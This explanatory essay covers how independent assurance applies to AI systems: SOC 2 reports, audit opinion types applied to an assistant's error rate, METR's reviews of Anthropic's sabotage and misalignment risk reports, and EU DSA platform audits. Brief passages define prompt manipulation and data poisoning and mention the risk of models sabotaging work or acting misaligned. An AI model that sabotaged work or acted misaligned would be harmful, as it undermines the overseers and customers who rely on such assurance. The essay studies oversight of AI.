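The auditor gives an opinion on the description, the design of the controls and, for Type 2, whether the controls worked. That opinion can be qualified, so a company may truthfully say that it "has a SOC 2" even when its auditor found a serious problem. Vendors also like to call themselves "SOC 2 certified". This is wrong because the report contains an accountant's opinion and has no pass mark, as the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki and her host discuss in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*.

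Some of a provider's controls work only if the customer also acts. The provider might assume that the lender sends new fee tables before they take effect and closes the accounts of staff who leave. If the lender forgets to send February's fee table, thousands of borrowers could be charged the wrong late fee even though the provider's controls worked. Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, which presents a 2024 benchmark study, gives an average of 8.9 customer-side controls in SOC 2 reports and 14.7 in SOC 1 reports. It advises customers to ask questions if a report lists none, because few modern services require nothing of the customer.

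### From the lender to the cloud host

The provider probably rents its language model from a model developer, which may rent computers from a cloud host. A SOC 2 auditor can handle these suppliers in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the supplier's controls, which requires the supplier's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the provider names the supplier and lists the controls it assumes the supplier has, but the auditor does not test them. Carve-outs are much more practical when the supplier is a large company with thousands of customers. Each company in the chain may publish its own report.

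| Company | What its auditor would typically test | What its report would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Who can change the assistant's instructions, and how the provider releases new versions | The model developer's and cloud host's controls, and the lender's fee tables |
| Model developer | Who can reach the model and customers' data, and how the developer handles outages | The provider's instructions and filters, and the cloud host's buildings |
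| Cloud host | Locks, power supply, hardware and networks | Almost everything its customers run on the computers |

A provider that uses a carve-out still has to check its suppliers. *How to Incorporate AI Controls into Your SOC 2 Examination* (2024), by Schellman, a firm that performs these examinations, says that an existing criterion on managing vendors should cover AI suppliers too. The provider's auditor might look for evidence that someone at the provider reads the model developer's SOC 2 report each year. As the developer's customer, the provider also has to run the customer-side controls listed in that report. If the developer assumes that its customers test the model for their own use, and the provider assumes that the developer has already done so, the model may never be tested for the provider's use.

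The report may not cover the right period either. Suppose the lender wants to know about January to March 2026, but the model developer's latest report covers the year to 30 September 2025. The developer may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since then. The letter is management's own statement, and no auditor has checked it.

Even if all the dates match, the lender could hold three clean reports and still have a worse assistant than before. Suppose the model developer follows its own release process and releases a new version on 1 March. The provider's compliance officer approves the switch, and the cloud host keeps everything running. The new version leaves out the five-day grace period more often. Every control described in the three reports worked, but none of the auditors had checked how often customers got a wrong or incomplete answer.

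Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that engagements on how well an AI system functions are more likely at developers, while those at businesses using AI may focus more on governance. That division makes sense for a hiring tool that one company builds and sells. It works less well for the lender's assistant, because the model developer has never seen the lender's fee table and cannot test whether the assistant quotes it correctly. The provider is best placed to run that test.

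### What a clean report says about the answers

A clean SOC 2 report on security provides almost no direct evidence about the assistant's error rate. It has some indirect value, because good controls over access and software changes make the provider's transcripts and version records more trustworthy and make it less likely that someone has tampered with the assistant's instructions.

Processing integrity is the nearest category, because it covers accuracy. Schellman calls it very pertinent to AI and suggests that companies monitor and correct invalid outputs, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). But in 2024 Schellman also described it as typically one of the rarest categories in SOC 2 reports, since it has generally been relevant only to companies that process transactions, such as payroll firms and claims processors. That was a general remark rather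 than a count of AI vendors. The lender can check whether the auditor's opinion on its own provider covers processing integrity.

Baker Tilly, another accounting firm, describes how the processing integrity category could apply to an AI system. The provider would use only approved training data, test the model for accuracy and bias before release, record each new version, and log and correct errors in its outputs. These controls are sensible, and an auditor can test most of them in the usual way. But in this category, the auditor measures accuracy against the provider's own commitments to its customers.

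Suppose the provider promises only to measure accuracy each month and investigate if more than 1% of answers are wrong. Its staff find an error rate of 3% in January, February and March, and investigate each time. The control has worked as promised, although customers received about 30,000 wrong answers. If the provider had promised an error rate of at most 1%, the auditor could hardly conclude that the controls had achieved it. A lender that wants the processing integrity assessment to cover the error rate should therefore get the 1% limit into the contract and check that the system description lists it as a commitment. Even then, the auditor gives an opinion on the controls and may never check enough answers to estimate the error rate independently.

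Schellman lists fairness, bias, responsible use and safety as subjects that do not fit well into any of the five categories. A vendor could get clean SOC 2 reports on security and privacy for a hiring tool that rejects most women.

### Adding AI to the criteria

The AICPA is revising its Trust Services Criteria, and a draft of the 2027 version is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The draft merges overlapping criteria and adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, automated decisions and the disclosure of AI-generated outputs. Prompt manipulation means wording a message so that a model ignores its instructions, and data poisoning means planting bad examples in a model's training data. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements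 starting on or after 31 December 2027, though firms may adopt them earlier.

These additions are points of focus, which help auditors and companies apply a criterion but are not requirements. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the AICPA's existing guide, a company's controls need not address every point as long as they materially meet the criterion. A provider that monitors its model poorly could therefore still meet the criterion in another way. The new points should at least prompt auditors to ask about the model, and make it harder for a provider to argue that prompt manipulation has nothing to do with security.

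In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for the system description, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). For AI, these criteria could matter as much as the first proposal. The lender cannot tell what the auditor left untested if the provider writes only that it "uses machine learning", without naming the model, its supplier or the tools the model can use. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists the system description, the risk assessment and the audit team's skills among the parts of SOC reporting that AI may affect.

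Companies that don't want to wait for the new criteria can get a "SOC 2+" examination, in which the auditor tests controls from another framework alongside the usual ones. Schellman suggests adding the 38 controls in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001, which include assessments of an AI system's impact. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has long run a scheme that combines SOC 2 with its own list of cloud controls. In July 2025 it published a similar list for AI, the AI Controls Matrix, with 243 control objectives, and later launched a programme called STAR for AI. The programme's entry level is a questionnaire the vendor fills in about itself, so a buyer who finds a vendor in the alliance's registry should check whether an outsider has examined the vendor's controls.

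These additions still concern controls. The pilot product that combines a SOC 2 examination with the AIUC-1 certificate goes further, because AIUC-1 includes technical tests of the AI product. Bramwell reports that the two partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, though "comprehensive" seems too strong because no set of tests can cover everything an agent might do. Combining the two is still a good idea, because a tester might get the agent to reveal another customer's data even if a SOC 2 auditor found that access controls worked all year. The lender would need to find out whether the accountant's opinion covers the test results or only the controls.

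An agreed-upon procedures report could answer the lender's question more directly than any of these. Sensiba, which sells such reports, says that SOC reports were not designed to independently validate a model's accuracy. For an agreed-upon procedures report, Sensiba can recalculate accuracy figures on a sample and inspect the records of how the company trained and validated the model. But the client decides what the accountant tests, and the accountant gives no opinion on whether that choice was fair.

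### The comparison with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Schellman recommends ISO/IEC 42001 certification over SOC 2 for demonstrating responsible use of AI, because the standard was written for AI and covers fairness and safety. Schellman sells both services and was the first body that the US accreditor ANAB approved to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Its point about coverage is still fair, because certification requires a company to assess how its AI affects people and a security-only SOC 2 report does not.

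However, the certificate gives far less detail. It names the company, the standard and the part of the business it covers, and normally lasts three years with a shorter check each year. It does not list which controls the certifier tested or which failed. In the example of 180 changes, a customer with the SOC 2 report could see that one approval was missing and ask why, while a customer with only the certificate would probably never hear about it.

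A SOC 2+ report that includes the ISO controls offers some of both, but it does not necessarily mean that the company also meets the standard's requirements for running a management system.

### "Fast and easy" reports

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. Over the past few years, software companies have started selling platforms that connect to a client's systems, collect evidence automatically, supply template policies and often introduce the client to an auditor. Automation can improve an audit because a program can check daily whether a database is encrypted, while an auditor working by hand might check once. But some of these companies promise faster and cheaper reports, and in February 2026 accountants who perform SOC examinations warned in the Journal of Accountancy that the reports could lose their credibility.

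If a platform sends an audit firm most of its clients, the firm may hesitate to report problems that would upset those clients. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* tells auditors to look closely at contracts that give a platform control over evidence or professional judgement, or that make the auditor financially dependent on it. Terms that limit the auditor's ability to set the scope and timing, or to communicate deficiencies, can also threaten independence. The company being audited usually pays the auditor and already benefits from a quick, clean report, so a platform adds a second business with the same interest.

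The most prominent accusations so far concern Delve, a start-up backed by Y Combinator. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds that the whistleblower described identical reports and the use of unaccredited overseas firms. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

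Templates could plausibly explain some kinds of similarity. Two small software companies may well have the same password policy, and their auditors may test it in the same way. Templates would less easily explain why two companies with very different systems had the same risks and sample sizes. Similar wording alone is not enough to show which account of Delve is right.

Inc. reports that several customers, including the AI vendors Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced that they were moving to rival platforms. Their moves show how a dispute about one compliance company can cast doubt on many AI vendors at once, though they don't mean that the vendors' own reports were false. IANS warns that if the certifications were flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences. The lender, for example, might have to explain to its regulator why it trusted a report without reading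 it closely.

The profession's main check on such work is peer review, in which other accountants periodically inspect a firm's engagements. Reviewers already had to select SOC engagements at firms that perform them, but they cannot tell from one file whether a firm's reports are all alike. Under guidance issued in May 2026, a reviewer may select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners if the firm's timelines look unreasonably short or there are other warning signs. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the reviewer then compares them with one another and with the previous year's reports. Engagements count as "nonconforming" if they have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because the firm did not design them around each client's risks. The firm may then have to change its quality controls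 or let an outsider review its completed work.

AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) treats the number of hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. This is a sensible place to start because an auditor can copy a report in much less time than it takes to test 180 software changes. The AICPA also planned, from 1 June, to contact review leaders early in the process, and it has subject experts recheck some reviewers' conclusions.

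Comparing five files should catch a firm that copies most of its reports. If 80% of the reports were copies of one another, a reviewer who picked five at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least two that matched. If only 10% were copies, the chance would be about 8%. A reviewer who chose the files with the fewest hours would probably do better. The lender can make a similar, smaller check by asking the provider who signed the report, how long the work took and which tests the auditor designed specifically for the assistant.

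## Audit opinions and what a qualified opinion on an AI system would say

After finishing the tests, the auditor has to fit the results into one of four opinions. In an unmodified, or clean, opinion, the auditor accepts the claim as it stands. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the newest Irish text of the international standard, has a small table for choosing among the other three:

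| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor knows of a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the claim apart from a stated problem. "Except for the effects of" means that the auditor found an error, while "except for the possible effects of" means that the auditor could not get the evidence to tell whether there was one. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects the claim, and in a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion.

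A problem is pervasive if it extends beyond particular items in the accounts, or if the few items it affects make up a substantial part of the whole. A faulty disclosure is pervasive if it is fundamental to readers' understanding of the accounts. If a manufacturer with a materiality of £500,000 overvalued its stock by £700,000, the auditor would probably give a qualified opinion. If it left out a subsidiary that makes half its sales, the opinion would be adverse. Anything pervasive would seem to be material already, but according to IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions ISA 705 (Revised and Redrafted)*, the board kept both words because the phrase "material and pervasive" was widely used and well understood.

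Missing evidence alone never leads to an adverse opinion. If management blocks access, the auditor must ask it to lift the restriction, tell the board and look for other evidence. If that fails, the auditor qualifies the opinion, withdraws from the audit or declines to give an opinion (a disclaimer). Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to draw "adverse inferences" from an unjustified refusal, and cite this standard as a precedent. The standard is milder, since a company that withholds all evidence gets a disclaimer rather than an adverse opinion.

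An auditor can also add an "emphasis of matter" paragraph to a clean opinion, highlighting a fact that the company has disclosed and that readers need in order to understand the claim. For example, if the provider of the lender's assistant disclosed that it had replaced the language model on 1 March, the auditor could emphasise the change. Such a paragraph does not change the opinion, so it cannot replace a qualification.

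The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2015) applies the same scheme to other subjects and describes it in text instead of a table. A qualified limited assurance conclusion adds "except for" to the usual negative wording. The example of an adverse conclusion is worded the same way at both levels of assurance, as is the example of a disclaimer.

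ISAE 3000 also covers cases where a company discloses its own failure. Suppose an AI provider states that 1.6% of its assistant's answers were wrong, above the 1% limit it had promised. The statement is true, but the assistant missed its target. The auditor can give a qualified or adverse conclusion on the answers themselves. If the contract requires a conclusion on the provider's statement, the auditor gives a clean conclusion and draws attention to the admission. A lender that checked only whether the conclusion was clean would then miss the failure.

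### Four results for the lender's assistant

Suppose the auditor is giving reasonable assurance on the 1% claim and marks a random sample of 299 answers. If none are wrong and the other evidence also supports the claim, the auditor can give a clean opinion.

Six errors in 299 answers (2.0%) neither support nor refute the claim. An assistant with a real error rate of exactly 1% would make at least that many about 8% of the time, and the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%. It is too early to use the table, because more transcripts are available. If the auditor extends the sample to 2,000 answers, a total of 12 errors or fewer would support the claim and 29 or more would refute it. A total between 13 and 28 would still be inconclusive, and if the provider then refused to release more transcripts, the auditor would have to treat the case as one of missing evidence.

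Giving the assistant a second chance to pass raises the sampling risk of these two pass marks from 5% to about 8%. A two-stage plan therefore needs stricter pass marks.

Twelve errors in the first 299 answers, or 4.0%, refute the claim. A true error rate of 1% would produce that many in fewer than one in 10,000 samples. The provider could still correct its statement before the auditor signs. If it refuses, the opinion will probably be adverse, because the claim consists of a single number and that number is wrong. A narrower claim leaves less for the auditor to accept in an "except for" opinion. The IAASB staff give a similar example of a narrow report on a company's water use, where several uncorrected material errors may lead to an adverse conclusion and a lack of evidence may lead to a disclaimer.

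Suppose the provider's software failed to save any of the 50,000 answers in Polish, and the other 950,000 were in English. A random sample of 299 of the million answers would include about 15 Polish ones. Under the sampling standard, the auditor would have to count each missing answer as an error, so the sample could not support the claim. But nobody knows whether those answers were wrong, so this is a case of missing evidence.

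If 0.5% of the English answers are wrong, more than 10.5% of the Polish ones would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. That is possible, so the gap is material. But it affects only one language and 5% of the answers, so a qualified opinion seems right. If the missing language made up 400,000 of the million answers, an error rate above 1.75% in that language would make the claim false, and the auditor would probably disclaim.

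For the smaller gap, the auditor might draw a separate sample of English answers and write:

> **Qualified opinion.** The provider states that at most 1% of the assistant's answers from 1 January to 31 March 2026 misstated a fee or a customer's rights. In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the missing Polish transcripts, this claim is fairly stated, in all material respects. **Basis for qualified opinion.** The assistant gave 50,000 of its 1,000,000 answers in Polish. The provider's software did not save them, and we found no other record of them. We therefore could not determine whether errors in Polish made the claim untrue. We checked a random sample of 299 English answers and found no errors.

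The last sentence goes beyond what the standards require, but it helps the lender see what the auditor did test. A full report would also identify the criteria, each side's responsibilities and the assurance standard. The lender could respond by sending Polish speakers to its call centre until the provider fixes the logs. It could not have known to do this from a simple pass or fail.

### "Pervasive" when one model has many uses

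The Polish example works because the auditor knows how many answers there were and how many are missing. A general-purpose model has no such fixed total. Suppose a model answers a billion questions a month, a million of them about drug doses, and gets 5% of the dose questions wrong. Dose questions make up a thousandth of the model's uses for its maker, but all of them for a pharmacy chain that uses it only for doses. The same finding could therefore lead to a qualified opinion for the maker and an adverse opinion for the pharmacy chain.

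The auditor may also be unable to tell whether a fault is confined to one use. If a company overvalues its inventory, an auditor can trace the effect through the accounts to profit and assets. But if a model gets drug doses wrong because it tends to accept whatever figure the user suggests, the same tendency could affect its answers about loans and contracts, and an auditor who tested only dose questions would not know whether it did.

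Company auditors must also disclaim an opinion in "extremely rare" cases where they have enough evidence about each of several uncertainties but cannot judge their combined effect. Such cases may be less rare with AI. An auditor might be fairly comfortable with the accuracy of the AI grader, the match between the test and customer versions, and the model's behaviour under test, but not know how problems in all three would interact.

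Separate opinions on separate uses would avoid some of this. IAASA does not allow a company auditor who gives an adverse opinion on the accounts as a whole to add a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. A model's maker could instead commission separate reports on coding, translation and medical questions. Readers would then need to know which reports it had commissioned but not published.

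### Dates, periods and later changes

An opinion applies either to a single date (for example, whether a policy was in force on 31 March) or to a period, such as the lender's quarter. The report also has a signing date, so readers know the auditor considered events up to that day.

Suppose the auditor signs on 20 April and the provider installs a new language model on 27 April. The opinion remains correct, because it covers only answers from January to March, and the auditor has no duty to test the new model. But the opinion is not much help to a lender deciding whether to keep the assistant in May. The auditor would have to respond to a new discovery about the quarter itself, such as missing logs, if it might have changed the opinion.

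More frequent reports only partly solve the problem of outdated evidence. Suppose the auditor reports every quarter and signs 20 days after it ends. At signing, the answers covered by the report are between 20 and about 110 days old. When the next report is signed, they are between about 110 and 200 days old. By then, a provider that updates its model every month could have changed it three or four times since the newest of those answers.

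### Expiry, re-examination and continuous assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. A material change to any of them would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed it. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on which changes are material. If the provider changes the assistant's instructions 180 times a year and every change counts as material, the certificate lasts about two days. If only a new model counts, a change of instructions that makes the assistant leave out the grace period would not affect the certificate.

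In 2025 Anthropic argued that its finding of very low sabotage risk from two of its models would also apply to future models within a specified scope. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Event-triggered re-examination means the auditor returns after a major change or incident. For the lender's assistant, the auditor might mark a new sample of answers after each monthly model update. If the real error rate is 0.2%, a test of 299 answers that allows no errors would wrongly hold up about five of the 12 updates each year. A test of 773 answers that allows up to three errors would wrongly hold up about one, but the auditor would have to mark more than 9,000 answers a year.

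METR has made a limited commitment of this kind. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and promised an updated review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. But this promise covers changes to the report, and the model could change without the report changing.

Continuous assurance would rely on automated checks of the live system. It suits things that change quickly, such as settings and answers, while Brundage and colleagues would examine slower-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year. Frequent checks can produce many false alarms, since a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 a year even if the assistant had not changed. An independent auditor also needs to oversee the checks, because without one they are only the provider's own monitoring.

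The closest working arrangement may be the one announced in October in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), under which a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". A team inside the company can notice changes that a visiting auditor would miss, but outsiders still have to wait for its next published assessment. The pilot that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 includes quarterly retests, which are more frequent than an annual audit but still periodic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March, much like the period an audit covers.

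### Badges and free-form reviews

A pass/fail badge is easy to read, and a certifier that hosts it online can take it down on the day the model changes, whereas a PDF of an old opinion may stay in a customer's files for years. But with the Polish transcripts missing, the certifier must either fail the provider over 5% of its answers or pass it without warning Polish speakers. Audits of large platforms under EU law use a three-grade scale, which at least has a middle grade.

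A middle grade can also be misused. An auditor afraid of losing a client might give a qualified opinion when an adverse one was due. The provider could then advertise that it had been "independently audited" and leave out the exception, much as vendors do with SOC 2 reports.

Outside reviewers of AI developers mostly write their conclusions in their own words. In its March review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It also found several supporting claims weak, and said its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without major incidents.

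In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample, among other things, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

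An accountant's opinion here would depend on the claim being audited. METR had enough evidence to agree that the risk is very low, which resembles a clean opinion, but it concluded that Anthropic's report does not establish this, which resembles an adverse one. METR could explain both points in a few sentences, whereas an auditor would have to settle on one claim before starting. Because METR had this freedom, readers cannot easily compare its conclusion with another reviewer's.

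Free-form reviews can also differ in ways that a reader might overlook. METR (2026) stated that its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5 were not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, so a reader could not treat the summary as an opinion on compliance. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An accountant would need to give a separate conclusion on each point.

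The company's control over publication varies too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but let METR share its main conclusions freely. This differs from a limitation of scope because METR saw the evidence. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much as shareholders trust an auditor whose working papers they never see.

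### How readers react

A modified opinion can have an effect before anyone outside the company reads it. Company auditors must tell the board in advance if they expect to modify their opinion and how they propose to word the modification, which gives the company a chance to correct the accounts. Something similar seems to have happened with METR's May review, since METR also reviewed planned changes to Anthropic's report and expected the public version to include them.

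Outside readers' reactions to a modified opinion are harder to judge. For company accounts, share prices are one possible measure, but a company with a modified opinion often has other bad news, so a fall in its share price may have little to do with the opinion. There is no comparable measure for most AI providers, and a provider that is free to keep a qualified report private will probably do so.

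Standard-setters have had to make assumptions about readers. For example, the IAASB staff leave the summary of work out of a disclaimer because readers might take a long list of procedures as a sign that the auditor had done enough to reach a conclusion. That is plausible, but researchers could test it by giving lending managers the qualified opinion on the assistant, a pass badge or a free-form review, and comparing how many in each group stop using the assistant for Polish-speaking customers.

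## The EU platform audits: the method applied by law to algorithmic systems

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly EU users to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and publish the report. By contrast, an AI provider with a qualified opinion can often keep its report private. The DSA auditor checks compliance with dozens of legal obligations, from writing clear terms and conditions to assessing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. Several obligations concern recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks the posts, videos or products each user sees. These audits are probably the largest trial so far of the accountants' method on algorithmic systems.

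### The method in legal form

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the audits, and most of its vocabulary comes from financial auditing.

| Part of the method | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Level of assurance | Reasonable assurance on every obligation, defined as "high but not absolute" |
| Risk analysis | An analysis of inherent, control and detection risk for each obligation before testing starts, with updates as evidence comes in |
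| Materiality | A threshold in numbers or words |
| Evidence | Relevant, sufficient and, in the auditor's judgement, reliable |
| Sampling | A representative sample, chosen without interference from the platform, with reasons for its size |
| Conclusions | Positive, positive with comments, or negative on each obligation, followed by an overall opinion |

The rules do not allow limited assurance. They also define a misstatement more widely than in a company audit, including errors in a testing environment that the platform provides. A platform that let the auditor test a milder version of its recommender would have made a misstatement even if all its documents were accurate.

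The three risks are harder to combine than in a company audit, because inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks the law, while control and detection risk concern misstatements in what the platform tells or shows the auditor. If a platform takes three months to deal with reports of illegal content and its logs record this accurately, it may well be breaking the law, but there is no misstatement to detect. Auditors therefore can't simply multiply the three risks, and the regulation only requires a reasoned analysis of them.

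The platform must give auditors access to its data, documents, IT systems, staff and premises, and explain its relevant algorithms, which is far more than the ability to query a finished system. But auditors have to test an algorithm only if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance or consider a test necessary. Any sample must represent the whole audit period, including changes to the service. Where relevant, auditors must also consider personalisation and groups such as minors when choosing the sample.

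A negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. The middle grade, positive with comments, means the platform complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks. It is therefore milder than a qualified opinion. If an auditor cannot reach a conclusion, the report must explain why.

### Few failures but mostly negative opinions

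KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 reports published in late 2025 with those from the year before. KPMG has a stake in the subject, since it audited TikTok in both rounds and AliExpress in the first. Anyone can check its counts against the public reports, however. The results for single obligations improved:

| Conclusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
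| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Yet 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion in 2025. Stripchat, an adult site, received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

The one-failure rule explains most of this. EY's audit of the Google Play app store (Google, 2025) lists 75 applicable obligations. If a service had a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would avoid every failure only about 1% of the time. At 11% it would almost never do so, which is why nearly halving the failure rate made so little difference to the overall opinions. Even at 1%, about 53% of services would get a negative opinion. In practice, some services fail several obligations and others fail none, so a few avoid a negative opinion.

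A platform must tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. In 2025, auditors gave 43% of the services they assessed a negative conclusion on this requirement, up from 15% the year before. A platform that failed only this requirement would get the same overall grade as one that failed 20 obligations.

Negative opinions under the EU scheme vary in severity, which a simple count of them doesn't show. EY's opinion on Google Play, for example, is headed "Qualified (Negative) Opinion" and concludes that Google Play complied "except for" the problems described in an appendix. In a company audit this would be a qualified opinion, but the EU scheme has no such grade. EY uses colours to separate full failures from partial ones, and partial failures that the platform has fixed from those it hasn't.

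The improvement on single obligations also needs some caution. Four of the services had their first audit in 2025, so the two years cover different groups of services. The percentages add up to 100% in both years, which suggests they exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If so, the figures improve whenever an auditor declines to judge something the platform failed the year before, as happened at X.

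### Open investigations

The Commission had several investigations open into X, Facebook and Instagram. According to KPMG, X's auditor gave no negative conclusion on any obligation in 2025 but still issued a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. The one-failure rule can therefore explain at most 18 of the 19 negative opinions. EY responded to the investigations into Facebook and Instagram by giving no overall opinion on either platform.

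EY's choice fits the rules better, because X had no negative conclusion that would make its overall opinion negative. The accountants' own scheme also points to a disclaimer when evidence is missing. X's headline result looks worse than Facebook's only because the auditors treated a similar gap differently.

Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed how all 19 reports from 2024 dealt with the obligations to assess and reduce systemic risks. Auditors issued disclaimers on these obligations for four services under investigation (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok). X was also under investigation, but in its first audit FTI Consulting gave conclusions on them, including the only negative ones in the group. In one instance, X said it had assessed data-related risks separately but failed to produce the assessment.

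X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, partly because they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. It then hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating X. Albert sees this as replacing an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The order of events supports that reading, although AliExpress also changed auditors and the DSA allows this. Whatever X's motive, readers lost a critical second opinion on the same obligations and could not tell whether X had fixed the problems.

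FTI's report was tougher, but it did not provide more assurance. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* shows that FTI used standards from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, while the other large firms used ISAE 3000. FTI described reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" but adequate given the likely benefits. An auditor could meet that description with much less evidence than "high but not absolute" assurance requires.

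Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* examines most of the 2024 reports, using EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube as the main examples. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because of open investigations, and KPMG skipped six of TikTok's. EY argued that it could not be sure its evidence was sufficient because the Commission might have significant contrary evidence. Holznagel replies that nothing in the DSA lets an auditor skip an obligation because a regulator is investigating it. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the reason.

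The auditors' position has some support. Their industry coalition, the European Contact Group, advises members to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditors have not seen. The regulation allows auditors to reach no conclusion if they explain why. Albert adds that auditors probably fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

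Still, an investigation is usually a good reason to test more. Under the regulation, outside signs of trouble can create the "reasonable doubts" that require an auditor to test. In October 2025 the Commission accused Facebook and Instagram of lacking an easy way for users to flag illegal content, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). This reporting tool was among the subjects EY had skipped at Facebook the year before. EY could have learned a good deal about the tool by trying to report some posts, without access to the Commission's files.

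### Platforms' own definitions as criteria

The DSA contains many terms, such as "timely", "frequently" and "without undue delay", that two auditors could easily interpret differently. The platforms often define these terms themselves. The Holznagel review found that Facebook interpreted "timely" handling of users' complaints as within 72 hours. A user counted as posting illegal content "frequently" after seven infringements in a year, and was then blocked for 24 hours. EY included definitions like these in its audit criteria, alongside the text of the law.

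Some of the definitions are weak. Google Play must let users communicate with it "rapidly". Google considers communication rapid if the required steps "do not hinder submitting the communication". A message that was easy to send would meet this definition even if the user waited a month for a reply.

Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook audit where EY explained that one of Meta's interpretations was inadequate. The contract between the two companies barred EY from interpreting the law. Holznagel objects that the auditor then tests compliance with the platform's version of the law, although the DSA requires an audit against the law itself. For example, Facebook and Instagram must offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Campaign groups complained that users' choice of this feed did not persist, but EY did not mention the problem. EY would have had to decide whether Meta had complied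 if there had been a clear criterion for how long a choice must last.

The auditors have a reasonable defence, because the regulation requires them to define their criteria on the basis of information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this covers only technical measures, but the wording is ambiguous. Undefined legal terms also do not meet ISAE 3000's requirement that criteria be reliable. If each audit firm invented its own meaning of "timely", one platform might pass at 72 hours while another failed at 48. Publishing the platforms' definitions at least lets outsiders criticise them.

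This defence would be stronger if auditors rejected definitions that are plainly too generous. An auditor can decline to settle what "rapidly" means and still conclude that a definition with no time limit is unsuitable. FTI came closer to this in its audit of X, where it used readability tests to judge whether the terms and conditions were clear.

EY used the same materiality threshold for Google Play obligations as different as running a contact page and explaining content moderation. It treated a problem as material if a control failed for more than 5% of the year, if more than 5% of cases contained errors, or if there was some other important departure in quality. A control could therefore fail for about 18 days a year without crossing the time limit. For the lender's assistant, a 5% error limit would allow 50,000 wrong answers a quarter, five times as many as the provider claims. That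 limit may be tolerable for a contact page, but it would be far too high for reports of threats to someone's life.

### No assurance on the algorithms

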